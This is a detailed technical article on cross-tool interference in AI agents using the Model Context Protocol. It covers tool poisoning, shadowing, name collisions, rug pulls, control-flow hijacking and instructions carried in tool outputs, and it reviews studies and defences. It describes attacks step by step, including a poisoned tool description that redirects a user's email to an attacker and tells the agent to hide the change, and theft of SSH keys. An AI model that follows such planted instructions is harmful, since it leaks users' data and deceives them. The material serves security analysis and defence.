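# Cross-tool interference in AI agents: shadowing, rug pulls and the safety of tools installed together

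## How an agent finds tools and reads their descriptions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a mailbox search or a database query. The model only writes out which tool to call and with what inputs. The host, the application that runs the agent, then makes the call. Most agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In MCP, a program that offers tools is called a server, even if it runs on the user's laptop. By July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its new specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

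Users routinely connect servers from several suppliers to one agent. The model reads text from all of them together, so text from one tool can change how the agent uses another. This cross-tool interference can affect even a trusted tool, one whose supplier and code the user has good reason to rely on, because it doesn't require any change to that tool's code. Tools can also change after the user approves them. Anyone deciding whether a set of tools may run together therefore has to ask whether the set is safe now and whether it will stay safe. The answers to both questions depend on how a server's text reaches the model.

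### One session from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a weather server and a mail server from different suppliers, and asks the agent to email a colleague the current weather in San Francisco. The message flow below follows the Model Context Protocol project's architecture overview (2026).

The host first creates a client for each server, a component that only holds the connection to that server. The weather server might be a local program that exchanges text with the host, and the mail server might be a remote one that answers over HTTP. MCP gives the servers no channel to each other. The host sends a tools/list request through each client, and each server returns its tool definitions. A definition contains the tool's name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts.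 It may also contain a display title and annotations, which are short hints about the tool's behaviour.

The host then merges the two lists into one and makes it available to the model. The connections to the servers are still separate, but the weather server's description is now in the same list as the mail server's, and the model can draw on both when it plans any step.

How much of the merged list enters the context, meaning all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step, depends on the host. MCP governs the exchange of messages and leaves managing the context to the application. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, says the specification requires a host to present every available tool to the model. But according to the official overview, hosts with many servers can load definitions progressively instead of all at the start. Two hosts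 with the same servers installed may therefore give the model different text, so a finding about one host may not apply to the other.

In the example, the model picks the tool weather_current and fills in "San Francisco" as the location and "imperial" as the units. The host intercepts this output, sends it to the weather server as a tools/call request, and adds the server's reply to the conversation. The model reads the reply, composes a message and picks the mail tool, filling in a recipient and a body. The host makes this second call and adds the result to the conversation too. The mail server has now received words from the weather server through the model's message, although the two servers never communicated with each other.

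### Where a server's text enters the context

A server's text reaches the model through three channels, and users tend to see little of any of them.

| Channel | When the model reads it | What the user typically sees |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Before any call, for as long as the host keeps the tool loaded | The tool's name or a short summary |
| Text inside the input schema | Together with the description | At most the inputs the model filled in, often shortened |
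| Tool result | After a call | A simplified version of the output |

The description is free text, and the protocol does not validate it, as Shen and colleagues point out. Each input in the schema can also have its own description, which accepts arbitrary text too. The server can return anything as a result, including text it fetched from elsewhere, such as a web page or an incoming email, whose author may be a stranger to both the user and the server's supplier.

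Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) provides the best-known evidence on what users see. The security company tested Cursor, a widely used coding agent, with a tool that added two numbers and took an extra text input. The tool's description contained instructions to read a file of server credentials and the user's private SSH key, put their contents in the extra input, and distract the user by explaining arithmetic. The agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed a summarised tool name, and even its expanded view did not show the full input, so the key never appeared on screen. The test covered only one host in April 2025, and its dialogs may have improved since.

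The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts make clear which tools they expose to the model, ask the user to confirm operations, and show the inputs before a call so that the user can spot data about to be sent out. The page does not require a particular interface.

A model receives everything in its context as one stream of text. A host can label each piece with its source, and developers can train models to give more weight to the user's words. But the labels are also text, and no mechanism in the model enforces them. The programmer Willison (2025) writes that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers also accept that language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an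 attacker's.

Ordinary software does not have this weakness in the same form. A comment in one library's documentation does not affect what another library does, because the computer never executes it. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) observe in *MCP-DPT*, an analysis of where defences in MCP systems belong, that conventional interfaces are typically static and machine-checked, while MCP puts natural-language metadata in the control loop. A tool's documentation can therefore influence the agent before any tool has run.

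### What the July 2026 specification says about tool lists

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change was to make the protocol stateless. There is no opening handshake or session, and each request carries the information a server needs to process it. Several of the new rules affect how far a host can rely on a tool list it has already received.

A server's tool list must not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests, but it may change over time and may vary with the credentials sent with the request. Even when a server follows these rules, a reviewer who fetches the list with a test account can get fewer tools than a colleague with wider permissions will get later. A hostile operator can also break the rules by varying the list in other ways, and a host that requests the list only once has nothing to compare it with.

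Replies to tools/list now include a cache lifetime in milliseconds. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* page, if a list arrives at noon with a lifetime of 300,000, the client can treat its stored copy as fresh until 12:05. The client in the official Python kit does this by default, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation. The lifetime is only a hint about freshness, and the server may change its tools before the time runs out. Because calls go to the live server, the model may spend those five minutes reading an old description of a tool whose code has already changed. Each reply also carries a scope, and a shared gateway may store a list with the scope "public" and serve it to any user.

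Servers can also announce changes to their tools. A client receives these notices only if it has opened a subscription that requests them and the server supports them. Delivery is not guaranteed, so the Model Context Protocol overview advises clients to poll as well. When a notice arrives, the client immediately treats its stored list as stale and fetches the new one, and the host updates the tools available to the model, even in the middle of a conversation. The overview describes no step in this refresh where the user approves the new text. An operator who has made a harmful change can also choose not to send a notice. To detect such changes, a host has to compare definitions itself, for example by pinning, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved version and refusing anything that no longer matches.

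The specification is strictest about annotations. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Four of the annotations are yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties. If a server supplies none of these, each defaults to the riskiest value.

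During the original review of tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it knew it could not trust. The compromise let each client decide how much weight to give annotations. MCP's maintainers report that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions. The maintainers also knew of no client that showed annotations to users in approval prompts. Even an accurate annotation does not help the model resist instructions in a tool's description or result.

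### Names for what can go wrong

The general problem is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite one demonstration in which the instructions were in the description of a calendar event. The agent read the description through a calendar server and also had access to a tool for running code.

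Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool definition. Invariant Labs introduced the term with the example of the number-adding tool that collected an SSH key. A poisoned definition enters the agent's context as soon as the host loads the tool, whatever the user's task, whereas a poisoned web page affects an agent only if the agent opens it.

Shadowing occurs when text from one tool changes how the agent uses a different tool. Invariant Labs demonstrated it in 2025 with a poisoned arithmetic tool that redirected email sent through a trusted mail tool. The agent does not have to call the shadowing tool, so a log of tool calls can contain only calls to trusted tools.

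In a name collision, by contrast, two tools have the same name or confusingly similar ones, either by accident or because an attacker has imitated a trusted tool, and the agent may call the wrong one. The Model Context Protocol specification calls for unique names only within a single server. It recommends that hosts tell tools apart by some method such as adding a server identifier to each name, and it warns against using the name a server reports for itself, since two servers can report the same name.

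The literature does not distinguish between these two terms. Rostamzadeh and colleagues define "tool shadowing" as the imitation of a trusted tool's name and description. Shen and colleagues group it with name spoofing and note that earlier studies used overlapping or inconsistent terms. The distinction matters in practice because adding a prefix to every tool name prevents accidental collisions and makes imitation harder, but does not protect against a description that refers to the trusted tool by its prefixed name. A scanner or benchmark advertised as covering "shadowing" may test only for imitation.

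A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs described rug pulls in which a server rewrites a tool's description, and compared them with packages in the Python Package Index that become malicious in a later version. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also count changes to the implementation. Their wider definition is safer to use because the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its name, description or schema.

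### What a registry listing assures

Many users find servers through a registry, a catalogue where developers list their servers. The official MCP Registry grew out of a community effort that began in February 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched it as a preview that September. It holds only metadata: a server's unique name, where to find it, and how to start it. The server's code is stored in a general package registry such as npm or PyPI, or runs on the supplier's own machines. The host gets the tool definitions from the running server, so the registry entry does not determine what text the model will read.

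The official registry does check who published an entry. Each server name contains a web domain or a GitHub account, and the publisher has to prove control of it, according to the Model Context Protocol project's description of the registry. This protects against one kind of imitation, in which a stranger publishes under a known company's domain. It is no evidence that the company's server is harmless, or that a publisher with a newly bought domain is honest.

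The registry leaves security scanning to the underlying package registries and to the marketplaces that build on its data. Its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", according to the Model Context Protocol moderation policy. During the registry's development, the security company Socket quoted Tadas Antanavicius, a maintainer, as saying that the team was deferring source-code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning until after the first version.

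Other registries are more selective. GitHub's registry opened with a curated directory of servers from partner companies and the open-source community, each with a link to its source repository. A reviewer can read that source, which helps if the server runs locally from the same code, but the operator of a remote server may be running different code. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that any registry, open or curated, can evaluate only static metadata at the time of submission, and harmful behaviour may appear only once the tool is running inside a host.

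## When one tool's description changes how another is used

Some harm occurs only when two tools are installed in the same host. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in its notice of 1 April 2025, which also described the number-adding tool and the SSH key. In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. When the user asked the agent to send an email, it sent the email to the attacker without needing to call the adding tool.

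### The email demonstration step by step

The adding tool's description began with an accurate line about adding two numbers. The rest was about email. It falsely claimed that the adding tool had a side effect on the email tool, so that while both were present, every email had to go to one particular address, which was the attacker's, to avoid a problem with proxying. According to the description, the system would find the real recipient in the body of the message, and putting the real recipient in the usual field would crash the application and lose all its data. The description also included an instruction to hide this from the user, on the grounds that it was only a technical detail.

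The model now had both the address in the user's request and what looked like the mail system's documentation to tell it where to send the email. The two did not openly conflict, because the false documentation presented the attacker's address as the technical route to the person the user had named. The model could therefore follow the documentation and still seem to be carrying out the request. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested descriptions that told the agent to use another server's tool. The transcripts were consistent with models treating the instruction as a precondition of the user's task, but the researchers did not check this against the models' internals.

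The model then made an otherwise normal call to the correct tool, but with the wrong recipient. Cursor sent the email to the attacker even when the user had explicitly given a different address.

The user had little chance of noticing the changed recipient. The agent mentioned it only in the arguments of the call, and Cursor's approval dialog at the time showed a simplified version of those arguments. A log of such a session shows a call to the trusted email tool and none to the adding tool, so a reviewer has to compare the address in the call's arguments with the one in the user's request to find the change.

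Other versions are harder to spot even then. In one listed by Shen and colleagues, the agent adds a bcc recipient. The person the user named still gets the email, so no one has reason to ask about a missing message. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a study of attacks on MCP servers, includes descriptions that alter the API paths another tool uses. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, reproduces an Invariant Labs attack on a WhatsApp tool, in which the agent put a long run of spaces before the stolen messages. Cursor's dialog did show the inputs this time, but the spaces pushed the stolen text past the right-hand edge, and Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default.

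### Why neither server's safeguards catch it

Many of the controls a host can place on a suspicious tool, such as asking for approval, filtering inputs, limiting the number of calls or running the tool's code in a sandbox, take effect only when the agent calls the tool. A cautious user might let the trusted email tool run automatically and require approval for the unfamiliar adding tool. That user would see no approval prompt in this attack, because the agent never calls the adding tool.

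Denying a model permission to call a tool doesn't necessarily remove the tool's text from its context either. In the kit for building agents on Claude Code, the model can still see that the tool is available, according to Anthropic's *Connect to external tools with MCP*. By default, the kit reduces this exposure by loading only the tool definitions the model needs for each turn, so an addition tool's description might never enter the context of an email task. But an attacker could write a description that matches a search for email tools, and developers can set a server's definitions to always load. A user who wants to be sure that a tool cannot shadow others has to disconnect its server from the agent.

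The email tool still runs the same code, and its description still matches any fingerprint the host took when the user approved it. It needs no new permissions, because the user had already authorised it to send mail to any address. Security specialists call this kind of attack a confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The email server cannot detect the fault from the call, which contains only a tool name and valid inputs. Without the user's request or the other server's description, it cannot distinguish the altered call from one the user intended. The server's operator can still limit the damage, for example by accepting only recipients on an approved list. The Model Context Protocol specification also lets a server reply to a call by requesting more input, so the email server could request confirmation before sending to a new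 address. This would help if the host passed the request to the user, but if the model answered it, the same false documentation could influence the answer.

Only the host has access to the user's request, both tool descriptions and the final call, so it is the natural place to check whether the user supplied the recipient.

### Independent tests on four hosts

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, found that hosts generally made no such check. They tested Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro where the host supported them, and ran each combination five times. The malicious tool's stated purpose was again to add numbers. The description they print is much simpler than Invariant Labs' version. It just tells the model that the actual recipient of any email is the attacker's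 address, with no story about a proxy.

The attack worked in most combinations on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, again without a call to the malicious tool. These three hosts passed the model's altered arguments to the email tool without further checks. Every host except Cline also collapsed call details by default, so the user saw confirmation that the email had been sent but not who received it.

Claude Desktop was the only host that sometimes blocked the call, with a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. In other runs it displayed the same message but made the call anyway. A tester therefore has to check what the email server received, because the message doesn't prove that the call was blocked.

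Li and Gao ran each combination five times to show that the attack was feasible, and they make no broader claim about how often it succeeds. Their models also date from 2024 and 2025. In Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests, success rates for tool poisoning in general ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model, so the choice of model now matters a great deal. A stronger model is less likely to write the altered call, but it does not give the host a way to recognise one.

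### What happens when two tools share a name

In shadowing, the agent calls the right tool with the wrong inputs, whereas a name collision can lead it to call the wrong tool even when the inputs are right. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers, so each host has to decide what to do when two servers publish the same name.

One tool's description often changes how another is used even when there is no attacker. *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 Microsoft survey, examined 1,470 servers from two registries and found name collisions between 775 tools. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers, "send_message" on nine and "execute_command" on eight.

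Some accidental collisions are easy to notice. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes an attempt to read a file through a server for the note-taking program Obsidian. Cursor sent the call to a GitHub tool of the same name, which failed because it required the name of a repository's owner. If both tools accept the same inputs, the call doesn't produce this error. Another post, *CRITICAL BUG*, describes running administrator commands on several machines through separate servers, and reports that Cursor sent calls to the wrong one.

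Hosts handle shared names in several ways:

| Rule | If two servers publish send_email | What a hostile server needs | Cost in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first | The earlier definition gets every call | An earlier place in the list | Calls can go to the wrong server without an error |
| Keep the last | The later definition replaces the earlier one | A later place in the list | The same |
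| Add a server prefix | Both stay available under different names | A name or description that leads the model to choose it | Longer names, which the host must also use when it makes the call |
| Reject duplicates | The host refuses to load the clashing tools | Only a matching name, if its aim is to disable the trusted tool | Some harmless servers won't work together until someone renames a tool |

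When a system keeps only the first or last definition, the result depends on their order, which users rarely think of as a security setting. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2026) studied the same mechanism in systems where agents delegate work to each other by name. Kumar tested seven open-source implementations with a trusted agent and an attacker's agent that shared a name. Six sent the attacker a request meant for the trusted agent, some because they kept the first match and some because they kept the last. The seventh published requests for both agents to one shared route, so the outcome depended on how the operator had configured it.

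In the six misdirected cases, however, Kumar found no transfer of the trusted agent's own credentials. If tools behave in the same way, a collision gives the attacker whatever the user was sending, such as the text of an email, but no control of the user's mailbox. Shadowing is worse in this respect, because the altered call goes to the server that holds the mailbox credentials.

The rule for handling duplicate tool names can also differ within a single product. Microsoft reported in 2025 that OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, raised an error when two servers shared a tool name. Kumar found that when two function tools, which developers define in code, shared a name, version 0.20.0 by default issued a warning and kept the last one. Developers who use both server tools and function tools should test how the SDK handles duplicate names for each kind.

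Prefixes avoid most of these problems if the host applies them consistently. Anthropic's kit builds each name from "mcp", the server's name and the tool's name, separated by double underscores. The user's configuration sets the server's name, so a server cannot choose its own prefix. Permissions also use the full name, so approving one server's send_message does not approve another's.

Cursor also used prefixes when Li and Gao tested it, but ignored them when making calls. They installed two servers with a send_email tool, each returning a different confirmation. The model chose the second server's tool by its full name, but the confirmation came from the first server. Cursor always called whichever tool came first in the list, which followed the order of servers in the configuration file. The company acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. A reader can repeat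 this test on any host with two harmless servers.

The separator can also cause trouble. *CRITICAL BUG*, written by a user of a November 2025 build of Cursor, points out that a single underscore is ambiguous if names can also contain underscores. For example, a server called "mail" with a tool called "work_send" and a server called "mail_work" with a tool called "send" would both produce "mail_work_send".

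The strictest rule is to reject duplicates. Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, refuses to register a tool whose name conflicts with an existing one. The main drawback is inconvenience, which Iyer (2026) measured for a related rule in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*. Iyer's strict policy rejects any call to a shared name unless the model also specifies the server, so it rejected every legitimate call that used a harmlessly shared name without naming the server. A milder version chooses automatically between servers that the user trusts equally, and rejects the call only if their trust levels differ. This removed the inconvenience and still blocked a low-trust server from taking a trusted tool's calls.

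Two tools can be equally trusted and still do different things, as Iyer acknowledges. The user with several machines trusted all of them, but an automatic choice between them could be disastrous. The strict policy is better for tools that delete, pay or run commands.

### Why prefixes do not prevent shadowing

A prefix makes clear which tool a name refers to, but this was already clear in the email demonstration, where the two tools had different names and the agent called the one the user wanted. Invariant Labs' malicious description referred to the email tool by its prefixed name in Cursor, so the prefix gave the attacker a more exact way to identify the target.

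Rejecting duplicate tool names has the same limitation. Of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 attack scenarios, 14 reused the name of a legitimate tool, and Pydantic AI blocked these before the model read anything. The rule had no effect on the other 31, and the framework passed tool descriptions to the model without inspecting them.

Iyer's resolver stops every attack in its benchmark's "shadowing" category, but that category covers only attacks that imitate a trusted tool's name. The resolver would still allow the altered email call, because the call names a real tool on the right server and supplies a valid address.

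### Ordinary references between tools

Descriptions often mention other tools for good reasons. A general file-reading tool's description may direct the model to a related tool that handles plain text better. Such references caused most of the false alarms when Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner over harmless descriptions. The MCP specification's design advice also relies on connections between tools. For example, if a server manages shopping baskets, one tool should create a basket and return an identifier for the model to pass to the server's other tools. The first tool's description should state how long a basket lasts.

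Some legitimate references to other tools look much like attacks. Li and Gao found a tool for listing emails whose description contained an attention-grabbing tag and an instruction to call a second tool that removes an email from the inbox. Both tools came from the same server, and the researchers did not treat the text as malicious, but it could surprise a user who only wanted to list messages. The description also gave the second tool's name without a prefix, so on a host that doesn't distinguish between tools with the same name, the call could go to another server. Li and Gao found five servers with this weakness.

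A reviewer therefore can't identify shadowing just from urgent formatting or a mention of another tool. Asking whose tool the text refers to and what the text changes helps more. A supplier gains little new influence by referring to its own tools, because it already controls them. Referring to another supplier's tool needs a reason, but there may be a good one. For example, a charting tool's description might sensibly suggest getting the data from whatever database tool is available, which affects the agent's next step but not the user's choices. Invariant Labs' description replaced an address the user had chosen and included an instruction to hide the change. It is hard to think of an honest reason for a supplier to do either to someone else's tool.

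An attacker can avoid both signs by writing a description that doesn't mention other tools or ask for secrecy. For example, the description might say that company policy requires a copy of every outgoing message to go to a certain archive address. Some companies do have such a policy, so a reviewer would need to know who owns the address to judge the description.

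## When a tool inserts itself into another tool's work or steers it through its output

Shadowing works without a call to the malicious tool, but other interference requires the interfering tool to run. The agent may call an extra tool just before or after a trusted one, which lets the extra tool collect or change the data the agent is handling. A tool can also return text that changes what the agent does next with other tools. In both cases the log contains a call to the interfering tool and the host can ask for approval, although the call usually looks useful.

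Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied extra tools of this kind in *Les Dissonances*. They define an agent's control flow as the order in which it calls tools during a task. In control-flow hijacking, a malicious tool's description leads the agent to add that tool to the sequence, usually right before or after a tool the attacker has targeted.

### How a tool gets a place beside another

If one tool's description specifies a special input format and another tool is described as producing that format, the model can reasonably call the second tool first. An attacker can therefore look for a popular tool with an awkward input requirement and write a helper for it.

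Sometimes the requirement is a piece of knowledge. A Yahoo Finance news tool, for example, accepts a company's stock ticker but not its name. When Li and colleagues added a tool that offered to convert names to tickers, the agent called it before the news tool, even though the model, GPT-4o mini, already knew the tickers and could use the news tool correctly without help. The researchers attribute this to the fact that models tend to prefer a tool's answer to their own knowledge, which may be out of date. That preference is often sensible, so it is hard to remove through training.

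Other helpers offer to handle a common data format, such as JSON. In one test, the agent called a tool that claimed to check JSON before it called a tool that runs shell commands. The checker didn't have to check anything, because the model receives a tool's description but not its code. A malicious tool can similarly get itself called after its target by offering to validate or summarise the result.

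Some tools offer a service that applies to many other tools. An agent may call a tool that explains errors whenever another tool fails. It may also call a tool that screens prompts for attacks at the start of every task, which gives that tool the user's whole request. Honest suppliers sell tools like these, such as ones that moderate text or check database queries, so a reviewer can't reject a tool just because it offers such a service.

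An attacker can also order the agent to use the attacker's tool. In the 2025 version of *Les Dissonances*, the researchers paired a search tool for the review site Yelp with a tool that offered to tidy up place names. Agents usually ignored the second tool when its description was mild. But at start-up, the tool fetched a new description from a remote server. The new description told agents to use the tool before every Yelp search, and they did. Anyone who reviewed only the published code would have seen the mild description.

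A malicious tool can also compete with its target for the agent's calls. An agent running Qwen 2.5 sent all 30 test queries to a search tool advertised as fast and none to the ordinary Google search tool. Li and colleagues then automatically rewrote tool descriptions to make them more appealing. Results varied by target and model. With some models, two search tools held up well, apparently because their descriptions already contained similar selling points. Llama 3.1 often chose whichever tool was listed first.

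### What the inserted tool can do

Neither of the two frameworks in the study lets a tool read another tool's results directly. The agent has to pass the data on, so the attacker gives the malicious tool an input for that data. The attacker can request the data in the tool's description, the input's description, or just the input's name.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues describe a user who mentions having $3,000 and asks whether to buy Apple stock. A tool for looking up stock tickers has inputs for the company's name and the user's net worth. The agent fills in both, although the tool needs only the name to find the ticker. In their experiments, a tool that supposedly checked locations received the user's physical address whenever the agent knew it. The stated purpose of collecting the address was to warn the user if the requested location didn't match the current one.

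The inserted tool can also alter another tool's input. In the stock example, it returns the ticker of a different company, Applied Digital. The news and price tools then report accurately on Applied Digital, and an analysis tool recommends buying at $36. None of these three tools is malicious, but all of them rely on the false ticker. The slides present this case only as an illustration, but a similar error occurred in the researchers' tests, where an altered ticker turned a request for Netflix's share price into one for Nike's.

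If the agent calls the malicious tool after its target, it can alter the target's result. One tool in the study was presented as a consistency check for financial data, but it raised the stock price in the result by 10%.

### The YouTube search example

LangChain, a framework for building agents, has a YouTube search tool that takes a single line of text containing the search words, a comma and the maximum number of videos. Li and colleagues wrote a helper tool and described it as a way to prepare this line.

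Suppose a user asks for videos about a presidential candidate. The agent reads both tools' descriptions and sends the candidate's name to the helper, which forwards it to the attacker's server. For most subjects, the server returns the search words unchanged and in the right format, but for this candidate it returns a correctly formatted search for a scandal involving the candidate. The agent passes this search to the search tool, which returns real YouTube videos. The agent then presents them as the answer to the user's original request.

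The search tool has returned genuine results for the wrong query. Its code is unchanged, and repeating the search would produce similar videos. As the *Les Dissonances* project page points out, the helper's reply contains no explicit instructions and is in the promised format, so a filter that looks for injected commands would find none.

A reviewer could compare the logged query with the user's request, but agents often reword searches for good reasons, so a changed query is less suspicious than a changed email address. Testing the helper in advance may also miss the problem, because the helper behaves correctly on other subjects and the attacker can change the server's rule at any time.

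The researchers built this demonstration by hand, and their automated test of the same search tool had mixed results. According to the project page, the agent called an automatically written helper before the YouTube search in all five rounds, but the helper failed to alter the search each time. A tool placed after the search altered the results in all five rounds. An agent may therefore call a tool without acting on what it returns.

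### How many tools were open to this

The automated test used a program called Chord. Li and colleagues began with 281 tools gathered between October 2024 and March 2025 from the public collections of LangChain and a similar framework, LlamaIndex. They tested the 66 that they could set up and run without a paid account or a complicated environment such as an online store. These ordinary tools served as the targets.

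For each target, Chord used GPT-4o to write two malicious companions, one meant to run before the target and one after. It then gave a fresh agent five different requests that called for the target tool. If the agent used a companion in fewer than three of the five rounds, Chord could rewrite the companion's description and try again. When hijacking succeeded, Chord ran more rounds to test whether the companion could collect the target's data or alter its input or result.

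The agent called a companion tool alongside 50 of the 66 target tools, which the paper reports as 75%. Companions collected data in 48 cases (72%) and altered inputs or results in 45 (68%). The paper's introduction describes these last two percentages as shares of the hijacked tools, but the counts show that they are shares of all 66 targets. As shares of the 50 hijacked tools, they would be 96% and 90%. The first version of the paper gives the same counts.

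A target counted as vulnerable if an attack worked in at least one of five rounds, in either position. This threshold is low, but many attacks worked far more often. Among the hijacked tools, the median success rate for companions placed before the target was 100% in both frameworks. For companions placed after it, the median was 60% in LangChain and 80% in LlamaIndex. Altering data was less reliable. Only half of the tools vulnerable to it had their data altered in two or more rounds.

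The 75% figure is the share of ordinary tools that a tailor-made malicious tool could attach itself to. It doesn't measure how common malicious tools are, and the 66 tools are not a random sample. The result means that a tool's good reputation gives little protection against whatever else is installed beside it.

The researchers also ran the LangChain companions with two other models:

| Model | Agent called the companion before the target | Agent called the companion after the target |
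|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are usually more exposed, because they better understand how one tool could help another. Llama 4 Scout often called both tools at once or produced invalid calls. But Chord wrote the companion tools with GPT-4o and adjusted them with GPT-4o as its default model, which may explain part of GPT-4o's higher rate. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

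The experiment also did not use MCP servers. The researchers argue that MCP is exposed too, because agents using it also choose tools by their descriptions. The mechanism should carry over, but the rates may differ, particularly on hosts that load only some tool definitions at a time.

### How existing defences fared

Li and colleagues repeated the attacks on ten of the hijacked tools with four defences in place. AirGap removes data from a tool's inputs if the user's request doesn't seem to require it. The tool filter uses a model to keep only the tools necessary for the request. Spotlighting puts markers around tool outputs and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. The injection detector is a small model trained to recognise injected instructions. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

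| Defence | Before the target: called | Collected data | Altered input | After the target: called | Collected data | Altered result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 49% | 18% | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| AirGap | 66% | 55% | 11% | 74% | 44% | 47% |
| Tool filter | 67% | 51% | 13% | 57% | 61% | 43% |
| Spotlighting | 60% | 59% | 19% | 79% | 40% | 35% |
| Injection detector | 77% | 50% | 20% | 76% | 61% | 29% |

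No defence came close to stopping the attacks, and some attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without one. The researchers attribute such increases to randomness in the models' behaviour. With ten tools and five attempts for each, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show whether any defence helped a little.

These defences failed mainly because they look for something out of place. Spotlighting and the detector are meant to counter instructions in outputs, but the companions returned only data. AirGap removes information irrelevant to the task, but the companions requested information that fitted it.

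The tool filter removed many of the malicious tools, and the researchers consider it the most effective of the four. But it also removed legitimate tools. When a user asked about stock prices, for example, it removed the search engine along with the malicious tool. The attack also succeeded about as often as it did without a filter once the malicious tool's description included a statement that the tool was necessary.

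The researchers also attacked two systems designed to separate tools from each other. IsolateGPT runs each tool in its own environment and asks the user before one tool can access another's data, but its planner still reads every tool's description. When the researchers added a tool described as adding tax and tips to a taxi fare, the planner placed it directly after the taxi-fare tool in all ten rounds. IsolateGPT would still ask for permission, but the user would have little reason to refuse a request to add tax to a fare.

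ACE first writes a plan from the user's request without reading any tool descriptions, then matches each step to an installed tool. This should make it harder for a description to add a step. The researchers instead wrote a malicious fare tool whose description matched the planned step more closely than the legitimate tool's, and ACE always chose it. ACE's design limited the attacker to replacing a tool, but it had no way to identify which tool was legitimate.

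### Outputs that carry instructions

The companions in Chord's tests needed descriptions that got the agent to use them in the task, but a tool with an ordinary description can also affect later calls through its output. *A2M* (2026), a study of attacks through MCP tools, considers an attacker who gives a tool a harmless-looking name and description and puts malicious instructions only in its output. These instructions can lead the agent to choose the wrong tools for the next steps, end the session early, or fetch private data and send it to the malicious tool as input to another call.

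The attacker can be someone other than the tool's supplier. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a developer's assistant read a malicious file from a public GitHub repository. The file's text led the agent to call a second tool and send out data from private repositories. Neither tool had to malfunction, and sandboxing did not prevent the attack because the agent already had permission to use both tools.

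*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines this problem assuming that the developers of the host and the server are honest. One of its cases is CVE-2025-53355, a vulnerability in a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers. The server returned a program's log to the agent, and text in the log could influence a later tool call. Logs often record what outsiders send to a program, so someone without an account on the system may be able to put text there.

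In 8 of the 32 confirmed vulnerabilities that Hou and colleagues used as a benchmark, content returned by a server contributed to a later harmful operation. They also scanned 15,452 server repositories and confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 of them. This total combines unsafe outputs with unsafe handling of inputs, so it doesn't show how common the output problem is. It also includes only flaws the researchers confirmed by hand, whereas any tool that returns outside text gives whoever wrote that text some access to the model.

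A tool's output can mislead an agent even if it contains no instructions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which agents made wrong decisions after malicious servers returned altered data in a valid format. They also describe replay attacks, in which an attacker reuses an old but valid output in a new context. For example, an attacker could return last week's stock price, which would pass any format check and contain no suspicious wording.

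### Why clean descriptions leave outputs open

A tool's output is harder to review in advance than its description because the output doesn't exist until the tool is called. A reviewer can confirm that an email tool returns the user's messages, but can't know what tomorrow's messages will contain. The host can pin an approved description, but most outputs have no approved version to compare with. The host also can't simply withhold the output, because the agent usually called the tool to get that output.

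*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook on building agents, recommends treating all tool outputs as untrusted data. It suggests filtering them and wrapping them in tags whose contents the model has learned to treat as data. These measures address instructions hidden in a web page or document. They would not have corrected the altered search in the YouTube example, because the model was already treating the helper's output as data.

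A tool description that the model has already read can influence the agent's plan from the first step, whatever the order of calls, whereas a tool's output can affect only what the agent does after that call. If an agent sends a payment and then opens a malicious email, the email can't change that payment, though it could cause another.

A tool's output normally lasts only as long as the host keeps it in the conversation, but the agent may save it in long-term memory, a document or a database. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, identifies memory and retrieval as sources of persistent attacks and cites work in which text planted in a knowledge database influenced later answers. Uninstalling a tool would not remove saved copies of its output.

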